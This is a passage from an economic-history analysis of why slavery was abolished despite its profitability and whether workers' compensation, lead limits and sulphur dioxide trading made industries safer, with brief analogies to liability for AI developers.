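Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807, while sugar was still very profitable. When it abolished slavery itself in 1833, profits were about half as high, though still positive. Williams's argument is therefore much weaker for 1807 than for 1833.

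Part of the economic explanation also holds for the earlier date. In 1806, abolitionists persuaded Parliament to stop British traders from supplying foreign colonies with enslaved people, presenting the ban as a way to weaken Britain's enemies in wartime. This removed a large part of the trade without directly challenging British planters. Economic and military interests could affect the order in which Parliament acted, even if they did not create the campaign.

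Williams also emphasised resistance by enslaved people. Tens of thousands rebelled in Jamaica at the end of 1831. The authorities crushed the revolt and executed hundreds of people, but it convinced many in Britain that keeping slavery would lead to further uprisings. The Reform Act of 1832 then abolished many of the small parliamentary seats that West Indian interests had used to gain influence, so by 1833 planters had less political power as well as less income.

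His argument about industry is separate, and it can be right even if slavery remained profitable until abolition. More recent work by Stephan Heblich, Stephen Redding and Hans-Joachim Voth supports the idea that wealth from slavery contributed to British industrialisation. If so, profits from slavery helped create an economy that could later afford to do without slavery.

### Compensation and the cost to Britain

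The British government paid owners £20 million for the roughly 800,000 people it freed, an average of £25 each. The total was about 40% of a year's government spending. The enslaved people received nothing, and most had to keep working as "apprentices", without pay for much of the week, until 1838.

Fogel and Engerman estimated that the cash compensation covered about half the market value of the enslaved people, and that the planned years of apprenticeship were worth nearly as much. On this estimate, owners lost very little, while taxpayers and the people who had been enslaved bore almost the entire cost. The compensation is further evidence that slavery was still valuable to owners.

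Ending the Atlantic slave trade took longer and cost more. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape (1999), in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, estimate that the campaign cost Britain an average of about 1.8% of its national income a year for 60 years, and that about 5,000 British people died in it. The yearly shares add up to slightly more than one year's national income.

Naval patrols accounted for only a small part of this. Most of it came from lost trade and more expensive sugar, so the estimate depends on what trade and prices would have been without the campaign. Even if the true figure were half as large, the policy would have been very expensive for Britain and damaged important economic interests. Kaufmann and Pape attribute it mainly to religious campaigners whose votes mattered to governments with narrow majorities. Some British firms may have gained from weakening foreign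 competitors, but those gains would have to be very large to explain why Britain accepted six decades of losses on this scale.

### Counting the cost to enslaved people

Most of the costs of slavery fell on the people it held. Hornbeck and Logan estimate those costs for 1860. They let c be the yearly cost to an enslaved person and r the enslaver's private cost. An enslaver uses forced labour until one more person's output is worth r, and takes no account of the rest of c. When one person moves from slavery to free work, where the wage covers the cost of working, aggregate surplus rises by

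c − r

Hornbeck and Logan set r at $60 a year, with $30 for the person's consumption and $30 for the purchase price. They estimate the cost c in several ways. The lowest estimate, $100, is based on the gang system. After emancipation, planters had to offer about 2.5 times the normal wage to get people to work in gangs, and most freed people still refused. Multiplying the $40 free income by 2.5 gives the $100. A second method adds $80 for enslavers' control over people's lives outside working hours.

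The highest estimates use the value of a statistical life, which economists calculate from the extra pay people want for dangerous work. If a worker wants 150% of a year's pay to accept an extra 1% chance of dying that year, the value is 150 times annual income. For an income of $40, that is $6,000, or $420 a year at 7% interest. The table shows the gain from freeing four million people under each method:

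| How the cost of enslavement is valued | Cost per person per year | Gain per year | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra pay for gang labour | $100 | $0.16 billion | 3.8% |
| Extra pay plus control of non-working time | $180 | $0.48 billion | 12% |
| Statistical life at 100 times income | $280 | $0.88 billion | 21% |
| Statistical life at 150 times income | $420 | $1.44 billion | 35% |
| Statistical life at 200 times income | $560 | $2.00 billion | 48% |
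| 150 times average US income of $130 | $1,365 | $5.22 billion | 125% |

Hornbeck and Logan's main estimates put the gain from emancipation at the equivalent of a 4–35% rise in productivity. They equate this to between 7 and 60 years of technological progress, which raised productivity by about 0.5% a year in that period. On the $420 estimate, enslavers gained only 7% as much as the cost they imposed, and 86% of that cost benefited no one. The gain from emancipation does not appear in GDP because most of it consists of rest, safety, family life and control over one's own time.

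These figures depend heavily on how one values freedom. The statistical-life method measures the payment people require to accept a small risk of death, and nobody can observe what payment they would require to be enslaved. Hornbeck and Logan do not claim that the two are equal, but they note that many enslaved people risked death to escape and that former slaves often described death as preferable to returning. The wage method has firmer evidence but covers only the harder work, leaving out violence, sexual abuse and the loss of children.

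The lowest estimate is also sensitive to the enslaver's private cost. If the full market price of $750 reflected yearly income from forced labour, r would be about $82 instead of $60, and the lowest estimate would fall from 3.8% to about 1.7% of GDP. The 35% estimate would fall only to about 32%. Hornbeck and Logan have good reason to use the lower price, because buyers in 1860 were also paying for expected growth. At either price, the cost to enslaved people exceeds the enslavers' gain.

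Acemoglu and Wolitzky reach a similar conclusion in their model of coercion, where force always makes people work harder but is always socially inefficient. They emphasise what employers spend on force, whereas Hornbeck and Logan's result would hold even if force cost nothing, because enslaved people would still do work whose burden on them outweighed its value.

Despite the gap between c and r, enslaved people could not buy their freedom. A person who lost $420 a year from slavery would have gained a great deal by paying an enslaver $750 once. But that person received about $30 a year, mostly in food and clothing, and had almost no way to borrow against future wages. Enslavers could also refuse to sell. Slavery could therefore continue even though freedom was worth far more to the enslaved than their labour was to anyone else.

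### Emancipation in the whole economy

Allen, Chen and Naidu (2025) ask in *The Economic Geography of American Slavery* what would have happened if all enslaved people had been freed and could choose where to live and what work to do. Their model covers every US county in 1860 and lets wages and prices adjust as people move. To estimate how much enslavers took, they compare payments for free and enslaved workers who did the same job at the same army fort. Owners received about 82% of what a free worker earned, while the fort covered food and other basic needs.

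In the model, emancipation is worth as much to an enslaved person as a pay rise of nearly 1,200%. Choosing how much to work is worth a 361% rise, keeping all of one's earnings a further 81%, and choosing a place and occupation another 55%. These rises compound to about 12.9 times the original level (4.61 × 1.81 × 1.55). Allen and colleagues regard this as a lower bound because the model leaves out violence and humiliation.

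They say their welfare estimate lies near the middle of Hornbeck and Logan's range, but the two studies differ about output:

| | Hornbeck and Logan | Allen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Change in total output | Falls by about 2% of GDP | GDP rises by 9.1% |
| Main reason | Freed people choose to work less intensely | Freed people move to more productive places and jobs |
| Effect on other workers' wages | Not included | Free workers' welfare falls by 0.7% |

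The 2% figure follows from Hornbeck and Logan's assumption that four million people each produce $40 instead of $60. They assume that freed people stay in low-paid farm work. In Allen and colleagues' model, freed people can move north and into manufacturing and services, and those sectors grow by more than a fifth.

Southern agricultural output fell by about a third between 1860 and 1880, close to the 29% fall in Allen and colleagues' model. But Black southerners moved between regions much less than the model predicts, probably because of violence, family ties and laws that restricted their movement. The 9.1% rise is therefore better read as an estimate of what full freedom could have produced than of what happened after 1865. In both studies, enslaved people gain far more than enslavers lose.

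### What profit explains about abolition

High profits affected how hard enslavers fought for slavery, but did not save it. At $750 each, the four million people enslaved in the United States had a market value of $3 billion, or about 72% of a year's GDP. Britain's compensation payment was around 5% of national income. Buying out American enslavers at market prices would have cost a much larger share, and southern states seceded before anyone seriously offered to do it.

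In the northern states, slavery ended with much less resistance. Northern enslavers held far fewer people and could often sell them to the South for a higher price. Most of these states also passed gradual laws that freed only the children of enslaved women, and only after many years of unpaid work. Pennsylvania's 1780 law, for example, let enslavers keep these children until age 28. Lower profits made abolition cheaper there, but voters and legislators still had to choose it, and many enslaved people never benefited.

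Delaware shows that even a very small economic interest could block reform. It had fewer than 1,800 enslaved people in 1860. Abraham Lincoln wanted the federal government to pay $400 for each of them, a total of about $720,000, which he calculated was less than the cost of half a day of the war. Delaware's politicians refused, and slavery remained legal there until the Thirteenth Amendment abolished it in December 1865.

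## Have higher accident or pollution costs made industries safer?

Making American employers pay for more workplace injuries probably reduced deaths from factory machinery, but deaths in coal mines rose. Strict limits on lead in petrol pushed oil refineries to adopt a replacement technology, while trading in lead allowances mainly affected which refineries adopted it. Before a permit market began in the 1990s, power stations' sulphur dioxide emissions were already falling, largely because railways had cut the price of carrying cleaner coal.

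### Compensation regardless of fault

At the start of the twentieth century, an injured American worker could win damages only by proving that the employer was negligent. Even then, the employer could avoid paying if the worker had knowingly accepted the danger or had also been careless, or if a fellow worker had caused the accident. About half the families of workers killed on the job received nothing. The rest received about a year's earnings on average, according to Fishback and Kantor (2000), in *The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation*.

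Between 1911 and 1921, more than 40 states introduced workers' compensation, which pays for injuries at work regardless of fault. Under New Jersey's 1911 law, the family of an average-wage worker killed on the job could expect payments worth about 2.5 years' earnings. Across all accidents, Fishback and Kantor estimate that the new system was 1.7 to 4 times as generous as the old one. Congress had already limited railways' legal defences in 1908. Aldrich reports in *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970* that the cost to a railway of a worker's death rose from perhaps $200 to $2,000.

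These changes made safety equipment more valuable to employers. In New Jersey, an insurer could expect to pay out $8.81 a year for each manufacturing worker on the average wage. In a factory with 1,000 such workers, machine guards that prevented a quarter of the injuries would have saved the employer about $2,200 a year, if the factory's premium reflected its claims. Under the old system, the same guards would have saved roughly $550 to $1,300. Guards that cost $1,500 a year would have paid for themselves only under the new law.

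Dangerous factories could still make money under these laws, which worked by making safety guards cheaper than injury claims. In most states, the expected benefits were 1% to 3% of workers' earnings, and employers recovered some of this by paying non-union workers less. Lower wages did not remove the incentive to prevent accidents, because a firm whose premium depended on its own accidents still saved money by preventing them.

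### Fewer machine deaths, more mining deaths

The economist James Chelius used death certificates from 26 states to study how laws on employers' liability for injuries affected safety between 1900 and 1940. He divided the number of deaths from machinery other than motor vehicles, 87% of which happened at work, by the size of each state's labour force. After allowing for state safety regulations, he found that workers' compensation reduced the death rate, as did earlier laws that had only limited employers' legal defences.

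David Buffum later reanalysed the data with more control variables. He found the same decline using Chelius's method, but other methods gave smaller effects that could have been due to chance. The evidence for factories therefore suggests fewer deaths but is not conclusive. Buffum also found that railway accidents fell after the federal government limited railways' defences.

Price Fishback found that workers' compensation laws were associated with a 28% higher death rate in coal mining, or about one extra death a year for every 690 full-time miners. He compared the 23 leading coal states from 1903 to 1930, controlling for mining regulations, coal prices, cutting machines, strikes and the number of days mines were open. Buffum, using his own sample, found a 19% increase. Better reporting could explain part of the rise, although the new laws affected the reporting of deaths much less than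 the reporting of minor injuries.

Fishback and Kantor attribute the difference to how miners worked. Many worked alone in remote underground rooms, and their employers paid them by the ton. A miner could earn more by finishing a load of coal before setting new props to support the roof, but this increased the risk that the roof would fall on him. Under the old rules, he would probably have received little or nothing for such an injury because he had been careless. Workers' compensation paid him anyway, so he had less reason to stop and set the props. This is an example of moral hazard, although the miner taking less care was still risking his own life.

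Employers had a reason to prevent these accidents, because insurers and state funds charged safer mines less. Some employers introduced first-aid teams and more safety training. But preventing roof falls required somebody to keep checking each room, and a mine foreman needed a whole day to visit 60 men, while a factory foreman could see that many in two hours.

A rough calculation shows why mine owners preferred to pay the claims. Among 60 miners, the 28% increase meant about 0.09 extra deaths a year. At the New Jersey rate of 2.5 years' earnings per death, compensation for those deaths cost about a fifth of one miner's annual earnings. An extra foreman would have cost at least a full year's earnings, so hiring him would have lost money unless he also prevented many non-fatal injuries. Even a daily visit from a foreman might not have prevented a roof fall.

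The law made employers pay more for accidents, but it also made mines more dangerous. Fishback and Kantor argue that miners were still better off, since they chose to work faster for more money and had better protection if they were hurt. This is reasonable if the miners judged the danger correctly.

### What employers changed

In Aldrich's account, the higher costs started the modern concern with safety at large American firms. These firms put guards on machines, required hard hats and safety glasses, and set up safety departments run by engineers. Machinery makers developed safer designs. In 1913, companies founded the National Safety Council to share what they had learned.

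In the steel industry, injuries fell from 44.1 per million hours worked in 1910–1913 to 11.7 in 1937–1939, and the death rate fell by about two thirds. Injury rates across manufacturing fell by 38% between 1926 and 1939. But other changes also made factories safer. Workers changed jobs less often, so fewer were inexperienced, and electrification brought better lighting and removed dangerous belts and shafts.

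A long decline in injuries is therefore weak evidence of the law's effect. Between 1931 and 1939, the injury rate fell by 21% in manufacturing and 23% in coal mining, even though Fishback's study suggests that compensation had opposite effects on the two industries. Aldrich attributes some of the improvement in coal mining to the move from underground to surface mining.

He also finds that the laws had little effect on small companies, whose insurance premiums were about the same however many accidents they had, so they saved little by installing guards.

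### The limit on lead in petrol

American refineries began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s because it was a cheap way to raise octane, which stops fuel from igniting too early in the engine. Lead also damages children's brains and raises adults' blood pressure, but the people who breathed the fumes could not make refineries pay for the harm.

From 1974, the government required petrol stations to sell unleaded fuel for new cars with catalytic converters, because lead ruins the converters. It then limited how much lead refineries could use:

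| Period | Main limit on refineries | Could refineries trade? |
|---|---|---|
| October 1979 to October 1982 | 0.5 grams per gallon, averaged over leaded and unleaded petrol | No |
| November 1982 to June 1985 | 1.1 grams per gallon of leaded petrol | Yes |
| July to December 1985 | 0.5 grams per gallon of leaded petrol | Yes |
| 1986 and 1987 | 0.1 grams per gallon of leaded petrol | Yes, using allowances saved in 1985 |
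| 1988 to 1995 | 0.1 grams per gallon of leaded petrol | No |
| From 1996 | Complete ban | No |

Small refineries had looser limits until July 1983.

*Policy-Induced Technology Adoption* (Kerr and Newell, 2001) studied how 378 refineries responded to rules on lead in petrol between 1971 and 1995. It tracked the adoption of isomerisation, a process that raises octane without lead, which 63 of the refineries installed. Refineries had little other reason to install it, so its spread is a good measure of their response to the rules.

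The study measures how strict the rules were for each refinery as

R = S·ln(B/L) + (1 − S)·ln(B/U)

S is the share of petrol sold in the region that is leaded, and L is the amount of lead allowed in leaded petrol. B is the 3 grams per gallon that refineries used before regulation, and U is the 0.05 grams allowed in unleaded petrol. The formula uses logarithms because each additional gram of lead raises octane by less than the one before.

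If half the petrol is leaded, lowering the lead limit L from 1.1 to 0.1 grams raises R from about 2.5 to 3.7, out of a maximum of 4.1. Kerr and Newell found that a rise in R of a tenth of the maximum increased the rate of adoption by about 40%. By that estimate, the lower limit would make a refinery about 2.6 times as likely to adopt isomerisation in a given year. They conclude that the lead rules, including the requirement for unleaded fuel in new cars, explain nearly all of the adoption.

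Larger refineries adopted isomerisation sooner, and so did those with equipment they could convert. Refineries with many others nearby were less likely to adopt it, probably because they could buy high-octane ingredients from their neighbours. The cost of isomerisation equipment fell by about 30% over the period, but the study could not establish whether this made refineries more likely to buy it. The study has much stronger evidence that tighter rules spread the technology.

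### What trading added

Trading let a refinery that used less lead than the limit sell the difference to one that used more. Suppose two refineries must each remove 10 million grams of lead. Removal costs one refinery 1 cent a gram and the other 6 cents, so without trading they spend $700,000 in total. If the refinery with the lower cost removes all 20 million grams and sells half the reduction to the other at 3 cents a gram, the total cost falls to $200,000 and both are better off, with the same amount of lead in petrol.

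Kerr and Newell found that trading affected adoption as this example suggests. The gap in adoption between low-cost and high-cost refineries was wider when refineries had flexibility than when each had to meet its own limit. High-cost refineries became much less likely to invest. However, Kerr and Newell also count 1971 to 1978 as flexible years, when refineries had no binding limit on their average lead content, so the comparison is not purely between trading and a fixed limit.

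Newell and Rogers point out in *The Market-based Lead Phasedown* (2003) that the research did not test whether trading increased adoption overall. A fixed limit might have led more refineries to adopt, because those with high costs could not have bought allowances instead. Trading reduced the cost of the policy, probably by hundreds of millions of dollars, but this is an estimate because the government did not collect complete data on allowance prices.

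Newell and Rogers attribute about 36% of the reduction in lead between 1979 and 1988, or more than half a million tons, to the limits on refineries. The rest came from drivers replacing old cars with new ones that needed unleaded petrol. Regulation caused that change too, but through a rule about cars rather than a price for lead.

Trading may have helped indirectly by making strict limits politically acceptable. The Reagan administration had considered relaxing the lead rules, and small refineries wanted relief. *Leading the Charge*, a political history of the programme, argues that the savings from trading mattered mainly because they created a consensus for regulation. If so, some of the effect attributed to the limits was due to trading.

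Flexibility also made cheating easier. About 600 businesses that blended alcohol into petrol unexpectedly joined the market, and their error-filled reports overwhelmed the government's checks. Some companies claimed allowances for petrol they had never produced, and other companies could resell those allowances several times before anyone noticed. The Environmental Protection Agency began auditing suspect refineries in 1985. By the end of 1986, it had brought 71 cases based on inconsistencies in companies' reports, with proposed penalties of $17.8 million. In 1987 it proposed penalties of more than $54 million in 17 cases. Newell and Rogers cite an internal agency report that found fewer violations as audits increased.

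### Sulphur dioxide and cheaper rail transport

In 1990, Congress capped total sulphur dioxide emissions from power stations, which cause acid rain. A power station needs an allowance for every ton it emits and can buy allowances from others. The programme began to constrain power stations in 1995, and allowances cost much less than experts had predicted. The low price seemed to prove that markets could find cheap ways to cut pollution.

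Ellerman and Montero, in *Why are allowance prices so low?*, found instead that sulphur dioxide emissions fell between 1985 and 1993 for reasons largely unrelated to the new law. The main cause was a steep fall in the price of carrying low-sulphur coal by rail from the western United States to the Midwest, where many power stations could now save money by switching from higher-sulphur coal. *The declining trend in sulfur dioxide emissions*, a later journal article, reports the same result.

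Suppose power stations would emit 100 units without a cap, and the cap is 60. The first unit costs $10 to remove, and each further unit costs $10 more than the one before. The stations have to remove 40 units, and the last costs $400, which sets the price of an allowance. If cheaper transport has already cut emissions to 80, they have to remove only 20 units, and the price falls to $200. Crediting the cap with the whole fall from 100 to 60 would then double its actual effect.

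Railways may have invested partly because they expected the law to increase demand for western coal. That could explain some of the later fall in transport prices, but the decline in emissions began five years before the law passed.

Kunce, Hamilton and Gerking argue that the permits had no effect on power stations' use of low-sulphur coal. They found that the railways carrying this coal from Wyoming had significant monopoly power. If a ton of it saves a power station $3 in permits, a railway without competitors can raise its charge by $3. The station then has no more reason to switch than before, and the railway receives the $3.

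Neither finding shows that the programme failed. Ellerman and Montero's data end in 1993, before the cap applied, so they cannot measure its later effect. Power stations could also respond to the cap by installing scrubbers, which remove sulphur from exhaust gases. And if rail prices rose again, the cap would keep emissions from rising with them.

### Conditions for success

The outcomes differed partly because four conditions held to different degrees:

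| | Can anyone measure the harm? | Does the payer control the risk? | Is there a safer substitute? | Is enforcement effective? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory machinery | Deaths and injuries are easy to count | Mostly | Guards and safer machines | Better for large firms, whose premiums reflected accidents |
| Coal mining | Deaths are easy to count | Only partly, since miners propped up their own roofs | Few cheap ones for roof falls | Mixed |
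| Lead in petrol | Refineries can measure lead | Yes | Isomerisation and other additives | Better after audits began |
| Sulphur dioxide | Monitors can measure emissions | Yes | Low-sulphur coal and scrubbers | Strong |

**Measurement.** Workers' compensation at first covered accidents but generally not diseases caused by work, which may appear years later and have several possible causes. California began covering these diseases in 1915, but only 23 states covered any by 1939, according to Fishback's overview of the system. An employer could therefore have to pay compensation for a crushed hand but not for damaged lungs. Even when emissions are measured, their price may not match the harm they do. A ton of sulphur dioxide does more harm upwind of a large city than in an empty region, but one allowance covers a ton in either place.

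The coal findings are the best evidence that whoever pays for accidents needs to control the risk, because factories and mines faced the same kind of law but had different results. An AI developer that runs a model on its own computers resembles the factory owner, since it can add filters and inspect logs. If people run downloaded copies, the developer is more like the mine owner, and might pay for accidents it has little power to prevent except by not releasing the model. The comparison with miners' caution is weaker, because outsiders can often do little to protect themselves from an AI-assisted attack, whether or not they expect compensation.

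A safer method spreads most easily when it also saves money. American railways began fitting automatic couplers and air brakes after 1888 because the equipment raised productivity as well as safety. Congress made it compulsory in 1893. Deaths from coupling cars fell from 1.73 per thousand train crew in 1889 to 0.78 in 1901. When no cheap alternative exists, making accidents more expensive may just lead to more claims, as it did in the mines.

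**Enforcement.** A law that raises accident costs can make firms safer only if they actually pay those costs. State agencies supervised compensation in Ohio and Connecticut, and families of workers killed in accidents there received on average about 99% of the weekly payments the law promised in Ohio and about 100% in Connecticut. Fishback and Kantor suspect that payments were less reliable in states that left disputes to the courts. Safety regulation was easier to weaken. In a separate study, Fishback found that large coal companies limited the scope of mining laws, pressed for rules that officials enforced more against workers than managers, and weakened enforcement.

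### How far the cases generalise

The coal result disproves the claim that higher accident costs always make an industry safer, unless better reporting explains the result. The cases are much weaker evidence that the four conditions are sufficient, because there are so few cases and they differ in so many ways that other lists of conditions would fit just as well. For example, success might depend on having a few large companies, or on paying workers by the hour instead of by the ton.

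Comparisons within each case are more reliable than comparisons between cases. Kerr and Newell observed hundreds of refineries under changing rules, and Chelius and Fishback used differences between states. But no study of these industries compares otherwise similar firms with and without a condition such as effective enforcement.

These cases may also make success look more common than it is. All three come from the United States, and researchers have studied lead and sulphur trading closely partly because the programmes became famous. Failed policies in small industries leave less data and attract less interest. In all three cases, people understood the main danger and had some technical remedies before the strictest rules took effect, which is not yet true of the most serious AI risks.

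A stronger test would start with every law that raised accident or pollution costs in a given period. Researchers would judge how well each industry met the four conditions before looking at what happened to deaths or emissions. If industries that met all four did no better than the rest, the list of conditions would be wrong.
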